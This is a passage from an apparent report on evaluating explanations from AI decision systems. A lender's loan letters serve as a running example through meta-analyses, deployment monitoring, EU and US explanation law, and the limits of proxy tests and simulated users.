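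Even experts may gain nothing from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed four datasets with 16 types of explained advice and 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than advice without explanations. In the paper's alternative, a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. This raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points and beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The lender should therefore also compare its explanations with other uses of the same money, such as a second officer for files on which the first officer and the AI disagree.

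### Results across many studies

Experiments differ in their tasks, users and explanations, so meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the average effect. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined studies of classification tasks and found that people performed better with an explainable system than without one, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. The later journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), also found that explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone.

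Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average benefit may be even smaller than the combined figure. The type of explanation made no significant difference to performance, so the lender can't expect much improvement just from replacing an attribution with a counterfactual.

Even when the average effect of explanations is small, their effects can differ greatly between situations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but the maps quite often made no difference or even made people perform worse. Benefits were less common in tasks focused on the image, such as classifying it, than in tasks focused on the AI. This makes sense, because a map of which parts of an image influenced a model is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the patient. At the lender,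 an attribution might therefore help a developer looking for faults more than it helps an officer deciding on a loan.

### Where explanations helped

Some apparent successes are weak evidence that explanations help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which example-based explanations increased accuracy when the AI was right. But the comparison was with people who had no AI assistance, so the gain may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. The officer in the table above also improves on the files where the model is right.

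Other positive results are more convincing. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of people who used an AI to help identify mushrooms, one of them at a science and art festival. Visual explanations led to more adequate trust in the AI and to more correct decisions. In the reviewer-matching study, Chen and Talwalkar's group also tested their own highlights, which marked similar passages in the two documents. Participants with these highlights did better than those who saw only the scores and those who saw the standard explanations.

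These highlights pointed to information in the documents that participants needed for their decision and could check for themselves, without explaining the model. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the AI's output. Mushroom hunters can do this to some extent because they have the mushroom in front of them. A loan officer who reads "debts added 11 points" can confirm that the debts are 9,000 euros but not that they should add 11 points.

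*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a way to calculate how much an explanation could help. The researchers estimate the best accuracy anyone could reach from people's unaided decisions alone, and then from those decisions combined with the explanations. If the two are nearly equal, the explanations contain hardly anything useful that people hadn't already taken into account, so even someone who used them perfectly would gain little.

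The paper applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations gave them little information they did not already have. The difference seems plausible, since people can usually tell whether a text is positive or negative but are much worse at detecting deception. In one dataset in *Beyond AI advice*, people without help recognised fake hotel reviews with an accuracy of 51.1%, barely better than guessing.

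*Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. The lender could have a few officers judge past files unaided, then look for patterns in their mistakes. If the officers notice high debts but don't realise that a self-employed borrower's new contract may continue the same work, the lender should use the screen space to tell them about the contract.

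## How are explanations evaluated after deployment?

When the lender approves its explanations in January, its test results apply to January's model, applicants and officers. A year later, all of these may have changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes of failure: incoming data shift or deteriorate, an outside data source fails, relationships that the model learned stop holding, or an update to one component interacts badly with another. These failures often go unnoticed because the software keeps running and its outputs still look valid.

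### The loan letter a year later

Suppose the lender retrains its model in April on newer loans, but nobody updates the software that computes the explanations. It still compares each refused applicant with people the lender barely approved the year before, who typically owed 5,000 euros. Barely approved applicants now owe about 8,000, so the letters list debt as a main reason for refusing people whose debts are ordinary.

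In June the lender starts taking applications through a website for freelancers. The model still counts every new contract as a new job, so freelancers read that they have not been in their job long enough. Most of the people who tested the letter before launch were employees, and this reason made sense to them. The officers have grown used to the explanations and now seldom open them. The table gives invented figures for the two months.

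| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right, on loans with known outcomes | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals where changing the two stated factors to a barely approved applicant's values brings the risk below 20% | 84% | 61% |
| Applications from self-employed people | 10% | 30% |
| Files on which officers open the explanation | 72% | 18% |

A manager who watched only the model's accuracy would see no problem.

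The applicant from January has spent the year paying off 5,000 euros of debt, because the lender's letter said that debts of 4,000 euros would have lowered the risk to 19%. The retrained model now estimates the applicant's risk at 23%, and the lender refuses again. The letter was faithful when the lender sent it, so no test before launch could have found a fault in it. The lender could prevent such cases by honouring its counterfactuals for a year, or it could at least warn applicants that the model may change.

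### Repeating the tests on live cases

Each month, the lender can rerun its faithfulness and stability tests on a sample of real refusals. To do this, it has to store the application, the explanation and the model version behind each decision. If it tested March's explanations on the model it retrained in April, it would be checking them against a model that didn't make those decisions.

In the example, these tests would reveal the fall from 84% to 61%, and its timing would suggest that the retraining caused it. With 100 refusals a month, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so the lender would notice a fall of this size but not one of 3 points.

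*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, recommends automatic alerts for declining explanation quality. It also recommends watching for changes in the pattern of explanations, which may indicate that the model or the data have drifted. But a changed pattern is not always a fault. If interest rates rise, for example, debts may affect the model's output more, and a faithful attribution should show this.

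Developers can look for the source of a change with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how an input was distributed in two periods. For each category of the input, they calculate

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and add up the results. Self-employed applicants rose from 10% to 30%, which gives 0.20 × ln(3), or 0.22. Everyone else fell from 90% to 70%, which gives −0.20 × ln(0.70/0.90), or 0.05. The total is 0.27, and a common rule is to investigate anything above 0.20.

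Repeated tests mostly help developers find and repair faults. The lender can also use them to judge the explanations if it decides in advance to stop sending letters automatically when results fall below a set level, such as 75%. The tests cannot show whether anyone understands the letters.

### Expert review

Credit analysts who read 50 letters a month would probably object to telling freelancers that they are new in their job. A faithfulness test would not catch this problem, because the model does use time in the job as an input.

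But analysts can easily miss rare faults. If 1% of letters are seriously wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing one. Analysts can also miss reasons that sound right but that the model did not use. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge, while lay people's trust depended on faithfulness. The lender could have analysts record their opinion of each letter before seeing its faithfulness result.

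Developers can use the analysts' comments to decide what to rewrite. The analysts' scores are a weaker basis for judging the explanations overall, because raters of explanations in other studies have agreed poorly with one another.

### Logs and habituation

Software can record whether officers open an explanation, how long they keep it open and whether they then overrule the model. The fall from 72% to 18% could mean that officers have learned how the model behaves and now open explanations only for puzzling files, or that they have stopped checking. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend tracking how users interact with explanations and warn of automation bias (trusting a system too much) and alarm fatigue (ignoring its warnings). Their guidance is practical, but it does not show how quickly people stop reading explanations.

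To find out which is happening, the lender could mix into the officers' queue some old files on which the model is known to be wrong and the explanation contains a clue to the error. The officers would know that such files exist but not which ones. If they overruled the model on 60 of 100 such files in January but on only 25 of a similar 100 in December, they have become worse at catching its mistakes. If they still catch 60 in December, the fall in how often they open explanations is probably harmless.

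Developers can use logs to decide what to ask officers about. Logs are a poor basis for judging the explanations, however, because neither frequent clicking nor frequent overruling is good in itself.

### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. This is probably how the lender would learn about the freelancers' letters and the applicant who paid off 5,000 euros for nothing. Developers can use the pattern of complaints to improve the letters, while each appeal is used to judge a single decision.

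Complaint counts are hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 refusals lead to 30 appeals, of which 12 succeed. The 40% success rate is weak evidence about the other 970 refusals, because people who appeal may have stronger cases. A fall in appeals could mean that the refusal letters have improved or that people have given up.

A bad explanation can prevent the complaints that would expose it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that people who don't know how a decision was made cannot detect errors in it or challenge it. If the credit register wrongly lists a late payment and the refusal letter doesn't mention late payments, the applicant has no reason to check. The lender should therefore also phone a random sample of refused applicants who didn't appeal, ask why they think they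 were refused, and check their files for errors.

### Field experiments

None of these records shows what would have happened without the explanations. To find out, the lender has to vary the explanations at random during real work. For example, it could switch off the officers' explanations in a random half of its branches for three months, then swap the two halves. Randomising whole branches stops officers from sharing explanations with colleagues who aren't supposed to see them. But with 20 branches, the lender is in effect comparing 20 units, no matter how many files they handle.

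Introducing explanations at different times in different branches would measure habituation. Some branches would get them in January and others in November, and all would use the same model in December. If officers who have had explanations for eleven months then open far fewer of them and catch fewer mistakes than officers who have had them for one month, familiarity is the likely cause.

The lender can randomly send each applicant one of two adequate letters and compare how many people correct an error or succeed with a second application, but it cannot withhold reasons that the law requires it to give. Repayment takes longer to observe, and the lender never observes it for people it refuses. Some groups, such as parents returning to work, may also be too small for a reliable comparison. An experiment is summative if the lender uses it to decide whether to keep or withdraw the explanations,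 and can be formative if it compares two drafts.

### Outside audit

An independent auditor has less reason than the lender to overlook a fault, and can ask for the evidence behind individual refusals. Auditors should rerun the tests on the stored model instead of accepting the lender's scores. Audits are summative, although developers can also use the findings. Their main weakness is the long gap between visits. An auditor who visited in March would have found nothing wrong with the letters, and might not return until the following March.

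### How good is the evidence for monitoring?

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine learning systems in use, of which 37 were academic and 57 were other material, such as practitioners' reports and tool documentation. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 included no formal evaluation of it, 24 included tests run offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine included an evaluation of monitoring in live production. For generative AI, the evidence came mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

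These figures cover all kinds of monitoring, and changes in feature attributions are one of many properties in the review. A lender buying a monitoring product should therefore ask the vendor for the product's false alarm rate and for cases in which it found a real fault.

Naveed and colleagues also found that existing tools automate detecting and reporting problems much more than investigating and repairing them. No source covered a whole system, from incoming data to the final decision. This matters for explanations because a fault can appear far from where it arose. If the credit register began to include mortgages in its figure for debts, the attributions would shift even though the model and the explanation software had not changed.

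### TRACE and its fraud-detection case

With so little evidence from live systems, a year-long record of explanation quality would be valuable. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, offers one, together with a framework of seven instruments. The central instrument is the Explainability Debt Score, the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation is good enough. Each explanation gets a quality score:

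quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the variation in the prediction that SHAP attributes to the eight most important inputs. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs. Stability measures how similar the explanations of comparable decisions are from one week to the next. Quality below 0.75 counts as a shortfall.

For example, an explanation with coverage of 0.80, agreement of 0.50 and stability of 0.90 has a quality of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.73, which is below the threshold. With agreement of 0.60, its quality would be 0.76 and it would pass. If the explanations for 115 of 500 sampled decisions are below the threshold, the Explainability Debt Score is 0.23.

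None of the three components tests faithfulness directly. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues in which specially built models made biased predictions while their explanations looked harmless. Two sound methods may also disagree.

Pathak describes a model that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Each week, 500 of its decisions were sampled, 60% at random and 40% from transactions above $10,000. The model's accuracy stayed at 98.46% all year, but its Explainability Debt Score rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.17 in week 26 and 0.23 in week 52. That week, auditors asked why the system had denied one transaction, and the team could not show that its explanation of the denial met the required standard. Pathak attributes 67% of the rise to a change in how often customers made transactions, an input whose population stability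 index (PSI) had reached 0.28.

The published numbers don't support Pathak's most striking claim, that a trend line in week 26 predicted the failure six months ahead. Pathak sets the limit for the score at 0.25 and reports a breach in week 52, but the score that week was 0.23. At the stated trend of 0.008 a week, the score would have risen from 0.17 to 0.25 by about week 36. At the actual rate of about 0.002 a week, it would have reached the limit around week 60. Neither rate matches the forecast of week 50. Pathak also writes that nobody was measuring the decline, yet describes the instruments as running from launch, so it is unclear whether anyone made the forecast at the time.

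Another claim is that transactions above $10,000 accounted for 0.18 of the final 0.23, although they made up only 12% of transactions. Even if every one of them had fallen short, they could have added at most 0.12 to a score for all transactions. The 0.18 is possible only if Pathak calculated the score from the sample without correcting for its disproportionate number of large transactions. In that case, 0.23 overstates the share of all decisions that fell short.

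The framework's strict daily check samples 100 decisions from each critical category and raises an alert unless all of them reach a quality of 0.90. Even if 99% of decisions in a category met this standard, the check would raise an alert on about 63% of days. The framework also includes a monthly expert review, but Pathak reports no results from it.

The case makes it plausible that explanations can get worse while accuracy stays the same, but it does little to support the forecast, the limit of 0.25 or the weights in the formula. Pathak designed the framework, has filed a provisional patent application on it, and reports on only one system. Pathak acknowledges that other fields need their own studies and that researchers should check the weights against the results of real audits. The lender could still use a weekly sample with extra cases from high-risk groups, if it corrected for the extra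 cases and replaced the quality score with its own faithfulness test.

### The European Court's standard

Auditors in the fraud case asked about a single transaction, and the law likewise protects individuals. A lender whose letters are faithful in 95% of cases must still give a proper explanation to everyone in the other 5%.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

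The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

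Under the Co-12 criteria, the ruling requires correctness and limits how much compactness can be sacrificed for completeness. It also gives some support to counterfactuals, since the Austrian court may find it sufficient to tell the woman how much different data would have changed the result. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, so if the lender sends its sentence about debts of 4,000 euros, it should also mention the payment record, the job and the savings.

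The Austrian court wanted the woman to be able to check the explanation. Its expert proposed disclosing the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the standard. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The lender therefore needs records that would convince an expert, even if applicants never see them.

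Court cases are a slow way to detect bad explanations. An Austrian court found in October 2019, more than five years before this judgment, that the company had not given the woman enough information.

The GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. If the lender's officers really decide each case themselves, the rule may not apply.

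### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system must have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

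When Article 86 starts to apply is open to argument. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026 in a consumer manual. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, then postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Chapter III of the Act, until 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They do not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

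High-risk systems already in service before the new date may be exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that only retrains its present model might argue that its design is the same. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The postponement also affects Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that organisations using them, such as the lender, can interpret their outputs. Pathak presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 and says enforcement begins in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that date to December 2027 for Annex III systems.

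Article 86 does not define "clear and meaningful". BEUC argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply here, and that an explanation should let people recognise a possible breach of the Act and complain about it. It also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and warns that without official guidelines the right could become a formality. These are a consumer organisation's proposals, so the lender could follow them as good practice, but doing so would not prove that it had met the law.

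### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your estimated risk was 31%" would not be enough. Lenders usually list no more than four reasons, often from a standard set of codes.

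The lender must also give the real reasons, not plausible substitutes. If an application's arrival after midnight was a principal reason for refusal, the lender would have to say so, even if it looked strange. The rule does not require advice on getting approved next time, so a bare list such as "debts, late payments" could satisfy it while leaving the applicant unsure what to do. Conversely, a European court might accept a counterfactual about debts together with a list of the data used, whereas an American lender would have to state which of those data were the principal reasons.

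Standard codes need checking whenever the model changes. Suppose the retrained model gives weight to the number of contracts a freelancer has had, but the lender's list has no code for this. If the software uses the nearest code, "time in present job", the letter no longer gives the actual reason. To catch this, the lender could compare the model's inputs with the list of codes before each update goes live.

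## When can tests in development stand in for studies with users?

The lender will change its model, reason codes and letters many times, and it cannot take officers off their work for an experiment after every change. It will usually have to rely on a quicker test, such as a faithfulness score, a quiz, or a language model playing the part of an officer. A quicker test can stand in for a user study only if both would lead to the same decision. A few research teams have checked this by comparing scores from quicker tests with what people did or thought.

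### Does a more faithful explanation help people more?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how faithful the explanations were instead of estimating it. They generated wandering curves and hid a small peak or valley in each one. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if it contained a peak and B if it contained a valley, and a heatmap highlighted a stretch of the curve as the reason for the label. The highlight covered the peak or valley in the fully correct version, and they shifted it sideways in the others so that it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of 200 online participants saw one version, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the labels of 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

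| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. A simpler explanation is that participants were already close to guessing at 70%, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

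Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could say that peaks and valleys decided the label. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those who saw heatmaps that were 70% correct, 40% agreed they understood how the AI worked, although nobody in that group got more than 15 predictions right.

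This experiment is the clearest evidence that faithfulness matters to people, because the heatmaps differed only in faithfulness. But the task was abstract and involved no real model. Every group also saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The percentages measure overlap with a known region, and the lender cannot convert its deletion score to that scale.

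Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested real image classifiers with 1,150 participants. People studied 15 images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. For a version of the husky and wolf classifier, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly by the last round, while people who had seen heatmaps from the Grad-CAM method predicted 84.1%. Three of the six methods helped people predict a classifier of leaves, but none helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

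Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A heatmap can direct people to a fox's ears, but if both species have similar ears, it doesn't show which detail matters.

These results are compatible with those of Baer and colleagues, who varied only faithfulness, and over a wide range. Colin and colleagues compared methods that also differ in how cluttered their heatmaps are, and they measured faithfulness with a deletion test, whose rankings depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. The deletion test may therefore partly explain the weak link they found. The lender has good reason to reject a method that is much less faithful, but little reason to prefer one because it scores slightly higher on faithfulness.

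### Do automatic scores match people's ratings?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. Across all the counterfactuals, six of the metrics had correlations of less than 0.1 with the overall rating. The seventh, which measures how much closer the altered case lies to its new class than to any other, reached 0.31. Some correlations changed sign between datasets. For example, a metric for how varied the changed features are correlated negatively with several ratings of explanations about mushrooms and positively with several about obesity.

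The paper concludes from the negative correlations that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. However, its rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it, so people may have preferred the opposite. Either way, a developer who chose counterfactuals by one of these metrics could please users of one system and annoy users of another.

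With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also compared the metrics with opinions, which are a poor guide to performance. The lender therefore has good reason not to replace a satisfaction survey with these metrics, but the study doesn't show whether the metrics predict better decisions.

In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) had 31 young adults rate heatmaps of distorted photographs. The ratings had only limited correlations with insertion and deletion scores. But the researchers had told participants to call a heatmap good if it highlighted the object in a correctly classified image. Such ratings measure plausibility, while insertion and deletion scores are meant to measure faithfulness, so there was no strong reason to expect the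 two to match.

Developers should check that a score can distinguish between explanation methods before asking whether it predicts human results. In *DocXEval*, the two faithfulness metrics that agreed with no others also did not reliably separate the methods.

### Predicting the model and deciding with it

A quiz in which people predict the model's output seems closer to real use than a computed score. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a quiz gives the same results as a decision task. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

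In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about meals, using explanations that either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the version that showed similar meals. In the other experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. Among the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient list. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the list. The prediction task did not reveal this difference in performance, or correctly indicate which explanation people would prefer when making the decisions themselves.

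Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the cause is how closely people attend to the explanation. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. A loan officer with forty files to clear can likewise decide on a loan without studying the explanation.

The researchers also watched 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the quiz. Talking about the explanations probably made them more attentive. This is a problem for developers because thinking aloud is a standard way to find out why people misread something. The lender can rely on such a session to find out that "debts" is ambiguous, but not how often busy officers will read the entry.

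Both experiments used paid online participants and one kind of task, so they don't prove that prediction quizzes always give misleading results. The researchers did repeat both with almost identical designs and got the same main results. The quiz still directly tests whether people can predict a model when they try, which an auditor may need to do.

Liao and colleagues propose designing simplified tasks around what matters most in the intended use. Officers mainly need to know when to doubt the model, so the lender could show volunteers an explanation and ask whether the estimate is likely to be wrong. This should be more informative than asking them to predict the estimate.

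A simplified task must also be hard enough for an explanation to make a difference. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a research team's account of its work in the DARPA programme, describes two tasks. In the first, people without training in biology classified breast cancer cells almost as well as the network after brief practice, so explanations could add nothing. In the second, which involved classifying five similar types of seagull, explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. If the lender had tested its explanations only on obvious refusals, it might have concluded that they were useless.

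### Language models in place of participants

A language model can take the same test as an officer at any hour and for very little money. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five published user studies with 14 language models as participants. They compared only how the explanations ranked, because earlier work suggested that language models often reproduce the main effects of human experiments but not the exact scores.

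A simulation can misestimate scores and still rank explanations correctly, they argue. Suppose officers get 70% of files right with one explanation and 80% with another, while a simulated officer gets 85% and 91%. The simulation is 15 points too high for the first and 11 for the second. Those errors differ by 4 points, which is less than the real gap of 10, so the ranking is still correct. If the officers' real scores were 70% and 72%, the same errors would give 85% and 83%, and the simulation would rank the worse explanation first. Language models are therefore least dependable for choosing between two similarly good drafts, which is when developers most want help.

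The results fit this argument. In a study of 70 healthcare professionals who each used one of three dashboards to improve a model, 12 of the 14 language models' rankings of the dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Even a random order of three dashboards would correlate positively half the time. The agreement was more impressive for film recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings of six kinds of explanation had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. Kenny and colleagues don't intend language models to replace user studies.

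Simulated users may also get good scores without using the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the texts, so a simulator that labelled every text correctly would score only 50%. Yet simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers.

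Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor". The simulators scored 71.2% with either. When the researchers hid the names of the classes, the best-scoring explanation revealed them.

A language model could likewise predict many of the lender's refusals by judging the applications itself, so the lender should count only how much the explanations improve those predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the model being explained is wrong. They also recommend including a worthless explanation that leaks the answer, to check whether the test gives it a high score.

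Simulated users may represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in tests of a customer service agent, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes. The paper did not test explanations, but a lender whose applicants differ in age, language and background should be cautious about testing explanations on simulated users instead of applicants.

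### What each kind of test gives up

Tests in development are fast enough to guide daily work. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that its team often wanted to compare thousands of settings for its software, and no team could run a user study for each. But these tests are less realistic, and Sokol and Vogt note that tests with real experts, models and tasks can give quite different results from simplified ones. Realistic tests are slow to organise, however. Chen and Talwalkar recall many logistical problems because their fraud analysts could take part only occasionally, between their regular duties.

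There is also a choice between learning what is wrong and reaching a firm verdict, and the two need very different numbers of people. Suppose 31% of officers would misread the word "debts", a rate that usability researchers often use as a typical figure for one problem. The chance that at least one of five officers misreads it is

1 − (1 − 0.31)^5 = 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 84%

Five people are therefore enough to find most problems of this size, but a rarer problem, affecting 10% of officers, would appear in only 41% of such tests. A test this small also cannot show that a problem has gone. If none of five officers misreads the new wording, the true rate of misreading could still be as high as 45%. The lender would need 59 readers in a row without a misreading to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

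To show that explanations improve decisions, the lender needs far more people. Suppose officers without explanations decide 70% of files correctly, and the lender hopes for 80% with them. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none. If each person decides one file, each group needs

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20))² / 0.10² ≈ 293 people

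Here 0.75 is the average of the two rates, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

Having each person decide many files reduces the number of people needed. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group with 20 predictions each, and assumed that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. On that assumption, the lender would need about 47 officers per group to detect its rise of 10 points. But in the group with fully correct heatmaps, the actual standard deviation was 23.7 points, which would raise the number to about 88. The lender should therefore measure how much its officers' scores vary before it sets the size of the final study.

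Developers also want to fix problems as they find them, but a verdict has to be about a single version. Suppose 20 officers test a letter and get 60% of their answers right. The developers then improve the wording, and 20 other officers get 80% right. The average of 70% describes neither letter. The change was sensible, but the lender has results from only 20 people for the version it plans to release.

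Insiders know where an explanation is likely to fail, but they also want it to pass. The lender's developers know that the model counts every new contract as a new job, which an outside assessor might never think to test. But a developer who has worked on a letter for six months may read an applicant's confused answer generously. The lender can have its developers list the cases that worry them, and have outsiders choose the final cases and mark the answers.

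### How tuning spoils a test

A test is no longer good evidence that an explanation works if developers keep adjusting the explanation until it passes, partly because a version can pass by luck. Suppose the lender writes 20 versions of its explanation, and officers can correctly predict the model's output 70% of the time with any of them. If the lender tests each version with 100 predictions, the best score will be about 78% on average, by chance alone. There is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one version will reach the 80% that the head of lending requires. That version would probably score about 70% if tested again on new cases.

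Developers can also fit the explanations to the test. If three of the test files involve mortgages, they will add a sentence about mortgages and the score will rise, even if the next hundred applicants have other problems. Officers who take part repeatedly remember the files and get used to the format. This can happen without bad faith, and it is fine during development, where the aim is to find and fix problems.

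To get a trustworthy verdict, the lender needs cases that no developer has seen, such as loans from the latest quarter held back by someone outside the project. It also needs officers and readers who have not seen earlier drafts, and assessors who gain nothing from a pass. The lender can use these cases only once, because they become development material if the explanation fails and the developers study the failures.

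If the lender can try as often as it likes, it could succeed by luck even on fresh cases, so it should report every attempt, including the failures. The DARPA team makes a similar point about research. In medicine, many drugs succeed in small early trials and then fail in large ones, and researchers publish those failures. But computer science offers little reward for a large study showing that an existing explanation method does not work.

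### Combining cheap tests with user studies

Sokol and Vogt suggest testing an explanation system as engineers test software, first in parts and then as a whole. The lender's developers would check the attribution code by itself, then check that the letter template picks the right factors and reason codes from its output. Next they would run applications through the complete system, and finally check whether officers and applicants can do what they need to do. The main advantage is that failures are easier to trace. If applicants misunderstand a letter whose factors and codes are correct, the developers know that the wording or layout needs work. Sokol and Vogt write that a correct explanation is wasted effort if it doesn't help anyone, and that a wrong explanation can be dangerous if it convinces people.

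Sokol and Vogt also argue that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only algorithmic tests, because researchers have already studied that type with users. This claim is too broad for the lender. They acknowledge that the results of user studies don't necessarily carry over to other uses, and a new algorithm might recommend changes that applicants find impossible. A safer rule is to consider whether the explanations users receive have changed. If new software produces the same letters faster, the lender doesn't need another user study, but it probably does if the letters are noticeably different.

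Screening is useful when there are too many candidates to test with users. Comparing ten explanation formats against a group that gets no explanation would take 11 groups, or about 3,200 people at 293 per group. Comparing only the best three would take four groups, or about 1,170 people. Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with cheap, noisy tests and running the study with real users only on the few candidates that pass.

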